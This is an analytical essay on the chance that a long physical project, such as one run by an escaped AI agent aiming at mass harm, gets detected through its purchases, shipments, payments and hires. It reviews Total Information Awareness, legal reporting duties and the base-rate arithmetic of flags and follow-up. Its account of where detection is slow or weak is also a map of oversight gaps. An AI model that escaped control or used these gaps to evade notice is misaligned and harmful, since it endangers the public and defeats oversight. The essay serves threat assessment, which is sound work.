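# How likely a long physical project is to be noticed: detection risk across many purchases, shipments, payments and hires

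## The claim that every transaction adds to the risk of being caught

A physical project is a plan that software alone cannot complete because it needs goods, places or human hands. Its detection risk is the chance that an outsider discovers it before it is complete. In 2002, American counter-terrorism researchers built a programme on the idea that this risk grows with every purchase and hire. The idea is now relevant to artificial intelligence, because an AI system that set out to cause mass harm would have to buy, ship, pay and hire through other people.

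An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, accounts and messages. Suppose one is running outside anyone's control. It can write, plan and pay, but it has no body, so it must buy goods from sellers, use carriers to move them and hire someone for any physical work in the plan. This scenario is still partly conjecture. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, lists breaking into systems and breaking out of containment as things AI agents have already done, but describes full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) likewise treats agents that earn their own money and pay for their own computing as an emerging prospect.

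Agents are further along in hiring. An agent can use ordinary freelance platforms to message a worker, fill in the forms and send the final payment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this lets the agent do whatever the worker can do, such as driving, moving objects and meeting people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected 303 task adverts from a marketplace built for AI agents and found that 99 had been posted through software channels. People can use those channels too, so the 99 did not necessarily come from autonomous agents. But the marketplace's data labelled all 99 as posted by humans, so workers have no reliable way to tell whether their employer is a person or an agent.

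### The argument and the reply

Two terms make the dispute easier to state. A contact is one purchase, shipment, payment or hire made for the project. A trace is the record or memory that a contact leaves with someone outside the project. People who expect such an agent to get caught reason roughly like this:

1. A physical project needs many contacts.
2. Each contact leaves a trace.
3. Each trace has some chance, perhaps a small one, of leading to the project's detection.
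4. Therefore the risk grows with every contact, and longer projects are likelier to come to light than shorter ones.

Sceptics reply:

1. The traces lie scattered among separate sellers, carriers, banks, platforms and agencies.
2. Most of them look ordinary when seen alone.
3. Only the combination would look suspicious, and nobody puts the combination together in time.
4. Therefore a project can leave a great many traces and still run little risk.

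Both sides accept that the traces exist, but they disagree about how much a single trace helps a detector. Defenders of the argument can grant that the chance of detection per contact is small and still point out that small chances add up. Sceptics answer that the chance can be so close to zero that no realistic number of contacts makes it matter, and that only fusion would change this. Fusion means combining traces or flags (judgements that a contact looks suspicious) held by different bodies so that they are seen as one case. An official who has to put a number on the risk can't get one from the argument as it stands, because "more contacts, more risk" is compatible with a total chance of nine in ten and with one in ten thousand.

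Both sides of the dispute cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the National Academies' *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program*, the hijackers' flight lessons, late ticket purchases, foreign bank deposits and telephone records could together have pointed to the attack, although no single action was unlawful. Popp, Armour and colleagues (2004) write in *Countering Terrorism through Information Technology* that terrorists have left detectable clues "in all cases", but that people generally understand what the clues mean only after the attack. This evidence is weaker than it looks because investigators who already know the culprits can pick out their records, and this doesn't show how many harmless people left similar records in the same months.

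### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, set up an Information Awareness Office to develop counterterrorism technology. Its director was John Poindexter, a retired vice admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. A court had convicted Poindexter in 1990 of misleading Congress in the Iran-Contra investigation, but an appeal overturned the verdict. Government Executive's *Terrorist-tracking tools* reported that his past and the office's mission both worried civil-liberties groups.

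Poindexter (2002), *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, gives the classic form of the argument. In this speech, delivered on 2 August 2002 at a DARPA conference in Anaheim, California, Poindexter presented Total Information Awareness, a planned prototype system for finding terrorists through data. He said that if terrorist organisations are going to attack the United States, "their people must engage in transactions and they will leave signatures", meaning the patterns a plot's dealings make in the records. In a later interview, American RadioWorks' *John Poindexter*, he explained that attackers have to travel, talk to each other, send e-mail and buy equipment and supplies. He added that the signal is very low against the noise of everyday transactions.

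Poindexter compared the task to anti-submarine warfare, "finding submarines in an ocean of noise". The comparison explains why he thought the problem was hard but solvable. A submarine always makes some sound when it moves, but hunters have to separate that sound from everything else in the sea. The comparison fits less well in one respect, because navies can record submarines and learn what they sound like, whereas plots are few and differ from one another, so someone has to guess much of the signature beforehand.

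He made a related point about "connecting the dots", a phrase officials often used at the time. One of the problems, he said, "is to know which dots to connect". This weakens a simple version of the sceptics' reply, which holds that scattered records are the whole problem and a shared database would solve it. An analyst with every record in one place could link almost any of them, but would still need some idea of what a plot looks like.

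The programme's answer was a red team, a group of experienced analysts and other experts who play the adversary. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes how the red team would imagine types of attack, drawing on past cases and on guesses about how attackers might adapt. For each type, it would work out the necessary preparations and the transactions they would involve. Analysts would then search databases the government could legally access, looking for the predicted pattern of transactions rather than for merely unusual behaviour.

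Testing this was difficult because, as the Department of Defense conceded, nobody can know for certain that a plot exists until after the fact. A search that finds nothing may have missed a plot, or there may have been none. Poindexter planned to use invented data instead. A simulation would generate billions of background transactions, the red team would hide the dealings of a made-up terrorist organisation among them, and the researchers would see whether their tools could find it. Because the testers would know what they had planted, they could tell when the tools missed it. But the result would depend on how closely the simulated background resembled real commerce, and on whether real plotters behaved as the red team imagined.

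In public, the programme's managers treated the argument as unproven. Robert Popp, the office's deputy director, told an interviewer in Technology Review's *Total Information Overload* (2003) that the research was testing a hypothesis. Two questions were still open: whether the signature is detectable in a world of noise, and in what part of the world's data it appears. Popp said opinion was divided on the second question. Many people believed that government databases already held the necessary data, split between agencies. Two of the 19 hijackers, for instance, had been on one watch list while the CIA and FBI were also looking for them. Others thought that some of the important records were in private hands. The second view seems more relevant to the agent in the opening scenario, whose contacts would mostly be commercial.

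These questions were never answered, at least in public. In May 2003 the Department of Defense told Congress, in a report required by an amendment named after Senator Ron Wyden, that tests of the pattern-finding tools on synthetic data were just beginning and had no results yet. For the 2003 financial year, the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* put the integration work at $10 million and the research programmes that might feed into it at $137.5 million. DARPA changed the name to Terrorism Information Awareness, saying the old one had suggested that the programme kept files on American citizens. On 24 September 2003 House and Senate negotiators agreed to cut off the money and ordered the office closed immediately, with an exception for certain foreign-intelligence tools, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department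 of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003).

The closure does not show whether the argument is right. Critics did warn of false alarms, but in a statement that day, Wyden cited the threat to privacy and civil liberties (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2003). The work also continued. Much of it moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, the National Academies noted, and Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006) named that agency as one of its biggest patrons. Evaluations may exist in classified form, but none are public.

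In a 2006 article, *Countering Terrorism through Information and Privacy Protection Technologies*, the managers, Popp and Poindexter, restated the argument as their "fundamental hypothesis" and reported promising experiments on easier tasks. In one, analysts with new software answered a question about Al Qaeda's weapons with half the staff, and wrote five reports in the time that one had taken by hand. In another, software sorted detainees at Guantanamo Bay by their likeness to known terrorists. These analysts started with a given question or group of people. Neither experiment tested whether an unknown group's purchases and payments stand out from everyone else's before an attack. Popp and Poindexter still listed that problem among the hypothesis's critical challenges.

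### From trace to detection in time

The argument's third premise, that each trace has some chance of leading to detection, covers three events, any of which may not happen. First, a person or program has to flag the contact as suspicious. Then an authority has to follow up on the flag by looking into the person or project behind it. Finally, the follow-up has to reveal the project before it is complete, and only this counts as detection in time.

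Each step has its own probability. Let *a* be the chance that a contact made for the project draws a flag, *f* the chance that a flag leads to follow-up, and *s* the chance that follow-up comes soon enough to reveal the project before completion. Their product is the per-contact detection chance, *q*, the chance that one contact alone gets the project found in time:

*q* = *a* × *f* × *s*

In an example with invented figures, a shop makes 1,000 sales, each to a different harmful project. Staff find 20 of them odd enough to report, so *a* is 0.02. The police investigate one in ten of those reports, so *f* is 0.1. In one of the two cases they investigate, they reach the project before it is complete, so *s* is 0.5. One sale in 1,000 therefore leads to detection in time, which makes *q* 0.001, even though every sale left a record in the shop's accounts.

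The chances can be multiplied because each applies only to the cases that survived the step before. *f* is a share of flagged contacts, and *s* is a share of the flags that someone followed up. Multiplying also means that strength at one step cannot make up for a failure at another, so alert shop staff add nothing if no authority reads their reports. The value of *s* depends on when the contact happens. A three-week inquiry may be quick enough for a purchase made in the first month of a project but too slow for one made two days before the end, even if the shop and the police act the same way both times.

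The marketplace that Mehta and Deshkumar studied shows that activity can leave a public trace without being flagged. Every advert was on public view and, between them, the adverts contained enough information for seven simple screening rules to pick out 52 of the 303, with one false positive. The marketplace had no such screening, so any flag had to come from a worker or passer-by who happened to find the task strange. The error rate would probably be higher on new adverts, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same adverts by hand. The adverts they picked out also concerned fraud, impersonation and similar abuse, which are far from mass harm.

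The relevant risk is therefore detection before completion. This is different from whether a project leaves traces, which it nearly always does. All the traces a project has left so far make up its detection footprint. A large footprint greatly helps investigators reconstruct a plot afterwards, but it protects people only if someone acts on part of it before the project is finished.

*q* is defined for one contact acting alone, so it leaves out cases where two or three unremarkable traces become alarming once somebody sees them together. If the sceptics are right that most contacts look ordinary, *a* is close to zero for most of them and *q* is smaller still. The chance of stopping the project then depends largely on fusion, meaning that somebody combines the traces.

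## Listing a project's contacts and who holds the records

To estimate *q* for a contact, an analyst first has to know who could notice it. Sellers, carriers, banks and workers each see a different part of a project, and their legal duties differ widely. For instance, a bank must report a suspicious payment to the authorities, while a courier who finds a parcel odd can usually deliver it without reporting it.

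### Purchases

A purchase leaves an order, an invoice and often a customer account with the seller. An online marketplace has its own copy of any sale made through it. Businesses generally keep invoices for several years in case the tax authorities ask for them. The police can obtain them with legal grounds, but otherwise hardly anyone outside the firm looks at them.

For most goods, sellers don't have to report a strange order. The main exceptions are goods that legislators have singled out as dangerous, such as explosives precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that someone could misuse to make explosives. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires sellers and online marketplaces to report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious. They may refuse the sale, but they must still report the attempt. The report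 must give their reasons and, if possible, the customer's identity. Sellers and marketplaces must also have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions.

The 24 hours run from the suspicion rather than the sale, so a shop manager who first becomes uneasy three weeks after selling something can still report it on time the next morning. The deadline improves *s*, because the authority hears about a flag quickly, but it does not raise *a*, the chance of a flag.

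Reports go to a national contact point in the country where the buyer made or attempted the purchase. These offices must be reachable day and night, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), a summary of the law. Most countries list one office, usually in the police, but the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 16 for Germany, one for each state. Two reports about the same buyer can therefore reach different offices.

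For the most tightly controlled precursors, sellers must also ask business customers for their identity, trade and intended use, and keep the answers for 18 months. Inspectors and police can demand to see these records. The record of a sale that nobody found suspicious can still help an investigation of the buyer that began for another reason. An investigator in the last month of a year-long project could still look up a sale from the first month.

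Britain has a similar system. *The Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* require a seller to report a transaction within 24 hours of coming to believe it is suspicious. All reports go to one government service, online or by telephone. The Regulations also require operators of online marketplaces to take reasonable steps to identify suspicious transactions and report them. The government's guidance, *Supplying explosives precursors and poison*, extends the reporting duty to businesses that use or import the chemicals, so a customer further down the supply chain may also have to report.

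These rules are still changing. The European Commission listed a review of the precursors regulation in its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026. In November, two committees of the European Parliament backed separate draft rules on chemicals used to make illegal drugs. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reported that online marketplaces would have to check sellers' authorisations before listings go live.

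Equipment sellers have much lighter duties. Under EU export law, an exporter must notify its national authority if it knows that goods are meant for weapons of mass destruction, but a seller who only finds a customer strange generally doesn't have to tell anyone. The EU's general rules for online marketplaces require identity details only from sellers. According to *The Digital Services Act*, a guide from Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC, a marketplace keeps these details for six months after its contract with the seller ends and passes them on only if the law requires it. They can help an investigator find the small trader who holds the record of an order, but they don't identify the buyer.

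### Shipments

A carrier's record of a shipment typically includes two addresses, a weight, a description of the contents and a series of tracking scans. The carrier largely decides how long to keep the tracking data. A shipment that crosses a customs border also needs a declaration, which the customs authority receives and the trader must keep, for at least three years in the EU. Customs officers use risk analysis to choose which consignments to scan or open, so a government body can flag a shipment without a report from a private firm.

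Firms in the supply chain have weaker duties than sellers of precursors. The clearest account is the European Commission's *AEO* (2026), guidance for customs authorities and traders published on 31 March. An authorised economic operator (AEO) is a firm that customs has vetted and given simpler procedures. It must have internal controls that can detect illegal or irregular transactions, and it must instruct its staff to tell customs when they discover "compliance difficulties". Beyond this, the Commission only encourages AEOs and everyone else in transport and logistics to report suspicious activity as soon as possible. The guidance is not legally binding and sets no deadline in hours.

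The Commission wants more reports from people who work in logistics because they know what is normal and can notice an illogical route or an uninformed customer, sometimes before customs has received any data. The Commission recommends that each customs authority name a contact point and share relevant information with its counterparts across the EU through a common risk-management system. National efforts vary. In 2025 Swedish customs gave 142 presentations to about 2,500 partners on how organised crime uses legal companies for smuggling, and signed 13 new cooperation agreements. Much of the guidance concerns smuggling through ports and depots, with warning signs such as broken seals and intruders, so the same vigilance may not extend to ordinary parcels.

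### Payments

Payments have the broadest reporting duties of the four kinds of contact. The payer's bank, the payee's bank and any payment firm in between record the names, the amount and the time. American and EU rules generally require them to keep these records for five years. A bank can see that a customer paid a seller, but usually not what the customer bought.

In the United States, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires every bank to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury on a form called a suspicious activity report. Police forces use the same name for a separate system. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, gives a bank 30 days to file after it first detects the facts, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If the matter needs immediate attention, the bank must also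 telephone law enforcement at once. According to the eCFR, money services businesses, such as firms that transfer cash abroad, have the same 30-day deadline and the same duty to telephone.

Banks in the EU must report promptly to their country's financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses these reports, but there is no EU-wide deadline in days. The unit can also question a bank. From July 2027, a new EU anti-money-laundering regulation (European Union, 2024) gives banks five working days to answer, which the unit can cut to less than 24 hours in urgent cases.

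A bank can thus take a month to file a report that a seller of precursors must make within a day. If the payment comes in a project's last weeks, a lawful report can arrive too late, unless someone at the bank recognises the urgency and reports it by phone.

Other authorities have only partial access to payment records. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) reviewed how police in 26 EU countries obtain financial information. Designated officers can search a national register of bank accounts directly, but only case by case. They can also ask the financial intelligence unit for information it already holds, though it may refuse. Before a criminal investigation begins, they usually can't ask a bank for its records. More than two thirds of the law enforcement authorities the Commission consulted wanted this power, mostly because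 it would be faster. Some preferred to go through the intelligence unit because it keeps their inquiries confidential.

Cross-border requests are slower still. Europol, the EU's police agency, made more than 160 requests for bank account and financial information in 2023 and 2024. It received answers to 75% of them after an average of 50 days, about a seventh of a year-long project. An EU country can take up to 30 days just to recognize another member country's order to obtain evidence.

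### Hires

When a project hires someone through a gig-work platform, the platform holds the advert, the messages, the worker's account and the payment record. It mostly decides how long to keep them, within the limits of tax and privacy law. Other workers may see the advert, and the police can obtain the rest with legal authority.

The worker also remembers the job. No law sets how long that memory lasts, and it may reveal more than any written record, because a person who goes to a site and handles the goods learns things that the seller and the bank never see.

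Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, a company that hosts users' content must promptly alert the police or judicial authorities once it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The crime may be past, present or likely in the future, according to the European Commission's agenda. The duty covers a gig-work platform to the extent that it hosts users' adverts and messages. But the Act imposes no general obligation to monitor what users post, whereas sellers of explosives precursors must have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions.

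Workers rarely have to report unease about a job. Some countries make it a crime to keep quiet about certain planned offences. In Britain, for example, anyone who believes they have information that might help prevent an act of terrorism must disclose it, but a worker who only finds the task odd doesn't hold that belief.

### Deciding what counts as one contact

When a project buys something from abroad, the seller keeps a record of the order, the bank of the payment, the carrier of the parcel and the customs authority of the declaration. By the definition of a contact, these four records cover three contacts: a purchase, a payment and a shipment. The customs declaration is a second record of the shipment, so the chance that customs officers flag it belongs in the shipment's *a*.

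An analyst could reasonably count the whole deal as one contact instead, as long as the value of *a* follows the same rule as the count. Suppose that out of 1,000 such deals, the seller flags ten, the bank flags three, and either the carrier or customs flags two, with no deal flagged twice. Counted as one contact, each deal has an *a* of 0.015. Counted as three, it has an *a* of 0.010 for the purchase, 0.003 for the payment and 0.002 for the shipment. Counting three contacts and giving each an *a* of 0.015 would wrongly triple the apparent chance of a flag. Separate entries make it easier to use different values of *f* and *s*, because the seller, the bank and customs report to different authorities at different speeds.

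Repeat orders are harder to count. Each one gives the seller another chance to notice something, but a clerk who accepted the first order will probably accept an identical second one, so ten orders give the seller fewer than ten independent chances. The law sometimes groups transactions. A seller of tightly controlled precursors has to check a business customer again after a year, or sooner if an order differs significantly from earlier ones. A draft standard from AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, treats transactions as linked if they have a similar origin, destination and purpose over a given period.

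A workable rule is to count a run of similar orders placed with one seller as a single contact, and to count a new contact when the request or the people handling it change. The run's *a* may still be higher than a single order's, because all its traces sit in one customer account, where an employee can see them together without combining records from different firms.

A hire is harder to count than a sale because a clerk normally considers an order once, while a worker can grow suspicious on any day of the job, or months later after reading the news. Counting a six-month job as one contact with the *a* of a single sale would badly understate the risk. Treating each working day as a separate contact would overstate it, because a worker who found nothing strange on Monday is unlikely to judge the same task afresh on Tuesday. It is better to list the hire once, for when the worker first considers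 the offer, and to record the length of the job beside it. The analyst can then assign a chance of detection to each week of the job as well as to the offer.

### An example with 100 contacts

The example is an invented project, with no particular goods or purpose, that makes 100 contacts spread evenly over 12 months. None of its purchases repeats an earlier order. The legal duties in the table come from EU law.

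| Kind of contact | Number | Who holds the traces | Duty to report suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 30 | Sellers and marketplaces | Firm for 3 purchases of listed goods; little or none for the other 27 |
| Shipment | 25 | Carriers, and customs for 10 that cross a border | Limited for vetted firms; voluntary for others |
| Payment | 40 | Banks and payment firms | Firm for all 40 |
| Hire | 5 | Platforms and workers | Platforms, once aware of a suspected threat to life or safety |

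Of the 40 payments, 30 are for the purchases and ten are wages. Five purchases involve no shipment because someone collects the goods. One worker stays for 120 working days, another for 50 and the other three for ten each, a total of 200 days.

The figure of 100 depends on the counting rule. The total is 35 if each purchase counts as one contact together with its payment and parcel, and each hire counts as one contact together with its wages. It is 295 if every working day counts as a new contact. Anyone given a number of contacts for a real case needs to know the counting rule before multiplying that number by anything.

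The table also shows only three contacts out of 100 in which a private company both knows what the project is buying and has a firm duty to report a suspicion about it. Companies have a firm duty to report suspicions for 43 of the contacts, but 40 of those are payments, where the bank usually doesn't know what the money bought.

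## Estimating how often one transaction is reported and followed up

Official statistics help estimate two of the three chances that make up *q*, the chance of a flag (*a*) and the chance of follow-up (*f*). Most of these statistics concern payments, so an analyst has to rely more on judgement for purchases, shipments and hires.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a flag. A bank's software raises an alert about a payment, and an employee then dismisses it or sends a report to the authorities. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 large American banks by their trade group, counted about 16 million alerts in 2017 and 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. An analyst who treated every alert as a flag would get a much higher *a* and a much lower *f*, but the product of the two would be about the same. It is simplest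 to count a contact as flagged only when someone reports it to an authority, as in the shop example.

### What happens to bank reports

FinCEN, the US Treasury office that collects suspicious activity reports, received 4.8 million from American banks and other financial firms in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Its British counterpart received 866,616 in the year to March 2025 (National Crime Agency, *SARs Annual Report Annexes*).

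Neither country publishes the share of reports that investigators follow up, and US law enforcement agencies mostly don't know it. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, found that these agencies usually keep no data on how useful the reports were, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped.

The most direct estimates are therefore old. Among the banks in the 2018 survey that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to senators in January 2018 on behalf of the banking industry, said that authorities followed up in any way on fewer than 10% of reports, and on almost none in some categories. Europol put the share in the EU at about 10% in 2017. The two American figures come from banks that wanted lighter reporting duties. They may also be too low, because a bank will count a report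 as ignored if a detective acts on it without contacting the bank.

Newer American figures are more precise, but they count database searches rather than how often reports are followed up. Investigators and other authorised users searched FinCEN's database 63.9 million times in the 2025 financial year, about 13 times for every suspicious activity report filed that year. This ratio doesn't show how much attention each report gets, because the database also holds older reports and other kinds of filing. Investigators also typically search for a name they already have, and such a search can't find a project that nobody suspects yet.

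A bank or another business had filed at least one report on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases opened in 2025 by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency. Only 11.7% of their cases began with such a filing, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. The agency opens a few thousand cases a year, so these reports start a few hundred of them, compared with 4.8 million filed. Other agencies open cases from reports too, but a report seems far more likely to support an existing investigation than to start one, and only reports that start an investigation count towards *f*.

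FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool, and 86% said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination. *f* could still be very low, because an investigator who opened one case from a report and ignored thousands of others could truthfully give the same answer. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

Very few reports concern anything like mass harm. In the 2025 financial year, 636 suspicious activity reports, or about one in 7,500, named subjects of the FBI's international terrorism programme. The British agency passed 1,101 reports, or about one in 790, to counter-terrorism police. These figures don't measure how often reports are followed up, because most reports are about fraud or money laundering and other investigators may have pursued those.

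Some reports require an official to make a decision. A British firm that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead. Firms made 57,666 such requests in the year to March 2025, 6.7% of all reports, and a decision took 2.8 days on average, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The official deciding on a request might not look into what the customer intends to do with the money.

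The source of a report also seems to matter. Private individuals sent the British agency 483 reports that year, and it passed 20 reports from individuals to counter-terrorism police, about 4%. The share for fully licensed banks was below 0.1%. A likely explanation is that people seldom write to the agency unless they have seen something specific, whereas banks screen millions of customers and must report whatever they can't explain. Twenty reports is a small sample, and the police may not investigate a report they receive. Still, an analyst has some reason to give a report from a worker or neighbour a higher *f* than one from a bank.

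At the opposite extreme, a record that reaches an authority without anyone having judged it suspicious is still only a trace. American banks, for example, must report large cash transactions automatically, and they filed over 167 million of these reports in the financial years 2014 to 2023. By the end of that period, law enforcement had opened 5.4% of them in FinCEN's portal, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The share actually read could be higher or lower, because a user who downloads up to 5,000 reports at once is counted as opening them all, while one who reads the main details in a list of search results is not counted as opening any. The number of resulting investigations is a clearer measure. Between 2020 and 2022, the tax investigators opened about 35 cases a year from cash reports, while banks and other firms filed about 20 million reports a year.

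### Reports from sellers

The EU's scheme for explosives precursors is the best-documented system for purchases, but most of the public evidence is qualitative. In June 2020 the European Commission adopted a programme to monitor the current regulation, and in 2025 it consulted the public as part of an evaluation. Its public overview of the law, dated November 2025, does not include the number of reports.

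An earlier evaluation covers the previous version of the rules. By January 2017, member states had told the Commission that reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts were increasing, according to a European Parliament summary. The increase could mean that sellers had become more alert, that there were more suspicious buyers, or that more shops had heard about the duty to report.

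The European Commission's 2018 impact assessment found that reports from sellers had helped the police stop planned attacks in several cases, so *a* and *f* can't both be negligible for these goods. But reporting varied widely between countries, and some businesses barely knew they had to report. Market research in one country found that many retailers didn't realise they were selling precursors. After many attacks, investigators reportedly found that a sales register already contained the attackers' real names, but a register could help prevent an attack only if the police received it in time.

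This evidence doesn't give a percentage, because the assessment mentions successes but not how many harmful purchases sellers failed to report. The authorities may not know that number either. The 2019 regulation has since tightened the duties, so *a* is probably higher now than the old evaluation suggests.

Trial purchases would measure *a* more directly. An authority would send test buyers to a sample of shops, have them behave suspiciously, and count how many visits the staff reported. The result would still depend on how closely the test buyers resembled real ones, because a shop that reports 60% of obviously strange customers might report 5% of customers who seem normal.

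### Why most flags are false

Authorities follow up on few reports partly because they have too few investigators, but the underlying reason is the base rate, the share of all contacts that belong to harmful projects. When this share is tiny, even an excellent test produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose 100 million people buy something in a year and 100 of them are working on a harmful project. A test catches 90% of the harmful buyers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces:

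- 100 × 0.9 = 90 true flags
- 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false flags

Only 90 of about 100,090 flags are real, or fewer than one in 1,000, even though the test classifies about 99.9% of people correctly. One buyer in a million is harmful, so a small error rate among harmless buyers produces far more false flags than true ones, although the test catches nearly all the harmful buyers.

Suppose investigators have time to look into 5,000 flags a year and can't tell which are the most promising. They follow up on 5% of the flags, so *f* is 0.05, and they reach four or five of the 90 harmful buyers the test flagged. Although *a* is 0.9, *a* × *f* is only 0.045.

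A stricter test could do better. If it caught only 50 of the harmful buyers but wrongly flagged just 0.01% of the others, it would produce about 10,000 false flags. The same investigators could look into about half of all the flags and would reach 25 harmful buyers. Although *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, *f* rises from 0.05 to 0.5, so *a* × *f* is more than five times higher. An analyst who raises *a* because of a campaign for more reporting should therefore also consider how the campaign affects *f*.

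Banks have good reason to report too much, because a bank risks far more by failing to report a customer than by reporting a harmless one. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 financial year. *EUII Group Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), a review by the Egmont Group, the international association of financial intelligence units, found that "defensive" reports (those a firm files mainly to protect itself) or poor-quality reports were a recurring problem in countries with less effective systems. Egmont said that such reports made it harder for the units to produce useful intelligence, as did limited resources in some countries.

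Real investigators don't choose flags at random, which is a reason to think *f* is higher for a dangerous project than for an average report. If they are ten times as likely to pick a true flag as a false one from the 100,090, *f* rises from 0.05 to almost 0.5. But they can only do this if the report contains something alarming. A seller may be able to describe a customer who couldn't explain what the goods were for, but a bank can seldom give such detail.

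### The case against searching everyone's records

Critics used the base-rate argument against Total Information Awareness as soon as the programme became widely known. Bobby Gladd, a statistician in Las Vegas, calculated that a system which cleared 99.9% of innocent people would still falsely accuse 240,000 of America's 240 million adults, according to Salon's *Is Big Brother our only hope against bin Laden?* (2002). At 80%, which Gladd thought more realistic but probably still too optimistic, it would falsely accuse 48 million.

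Charles Peña, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly told congressional staff that the system would be useless because it would wrongly identify almost as many people as it correctly identified, according to Government Executive's *Critics say Defense 'total information awareness' impractical* (2002). As reported, this claim greatly understates the problem. In the example with 100 million buyers, there are over 1,000 false flags for every true one. The claim also doesn't support his conclusion, because a list in which slightly more than half the people were real plotters would be very useful to police.

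In 2006, Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute raised a different objection, that terrorist attacks are too rare and too varied to provide a reliable pattern for software to learn. Companies can train software to recognise credit-card fraud because they have a huge number of past cases. If Jonas and Harper are right, the assumption that a test would catch 90% of harmful buyers is far too generous, and even unlimited investigators would not solve the problem. The US National Research Council similarly concluded in 2008 that automatically identifying terrorists by data mining was neither feasible nor a desirable goal for research.

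Computer scientists who supported research on the programme accepted that there would be false alarms. Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, a data-mining specialist, told Salon that the police already pursue many innocent people. In the hunt for the Washington sniper in 2002, for instance, the public made thousands of calls, almost all about people who had nothing to do with the shootings. Piatetsky-Shapiro thought that software might improve the ratio of useful leads to false ones. His point is fair as far as the burden of false alarms goes, since a flag need not lead to an arrest or even a visit, and an investigator might dismiss many flags after a few minutes at a computer.

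A quick second check can help a great deal. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags in the example and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about one in 13 is real. But the check has to use information that the first test didn't, because reviewing the same information again would mostly repeat the same mistakes. Another company or agency often holds that new information.

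The critics' arithmetic is correct, and it explains why searching the whole population is a poor way to find a plot. But it doesn't follow that every flag is nearly worthless, because a flag's value depends on who is being tested.

### Starting with fewer people

Jeffrey Ullman, a database researcher at Stanford University who supported the programme, suggested looking for unusual coincidences among people with known links to Al Qaeda. A test that is useless for a whole country may work well in a small group where harmful people are much more common.

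Buyers of one controlled good are another such group. Suppose 10,000 people buy it in a year and ten of them are harmful, so the base rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. The same test now produces nine true flags and about ten false ones, so nearly half of the flags are real. Investigators can easily look into all 19.

These assumptions are generous, because ten harmful buyers a year is a lot and few shops are as accurate as the imaginary test. If instead only one of the 10,000 buyers is harmful, and sellers have a 30% chance of flagging that buyer and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others, they produce on average 0.3 true flags and 100 false ones a year. About one flag in 330 is then real.

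| | All buyers | Buyers of one controlled good, accurate test | Buyers of one controlled good, weaker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful buyers | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Harmful buyers caught | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Harmless buyers flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| True flags | 90 | 9 | 0.3 |
| False flags | About 100,000 | About 10 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.09% | 47% | 0.3% |

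In the weaker version, almost all flags are still false, but there are only about 100. A national police force could investigate every one, which would make *f* close to 1. The main benefit of a small group is therefore that investigators don't need an accurate test, as long as the number of flags stays manageable.

This also explains how reports about precursors could help stop attacks even though most bank reports seem to lead nowhere. The police can treat an unusual report about a dangerous chemical as urgent, but they can't do that for each of 4.8 million financial reports. The advantage is limited to contacts within such a group, which in the example project are the three purchases of listed goods out of 100 contacts. The same reasoning might apply to a flag about someone the police already suspect, but then the investigation began before the contact.

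### Ranges for *a* and *f*

The ranges below are for a contact made by a harmful project that nobody is yet investigating. They are wide because the evidence is poor, and only the payment figures are based on much measurement.

| Kind of contact | *a* | *f* | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.00002 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.1 | *a* inferred from official figures; *f* from old surveys |
| Purchase of a listed good | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Both guessed |
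| Other purchase, or a shipment | 0.0001 to 0.005 | 0.01 to 0.1 | *a* guessed; *f* borrowed from payments |
| Hire | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.3 | Both guessed |

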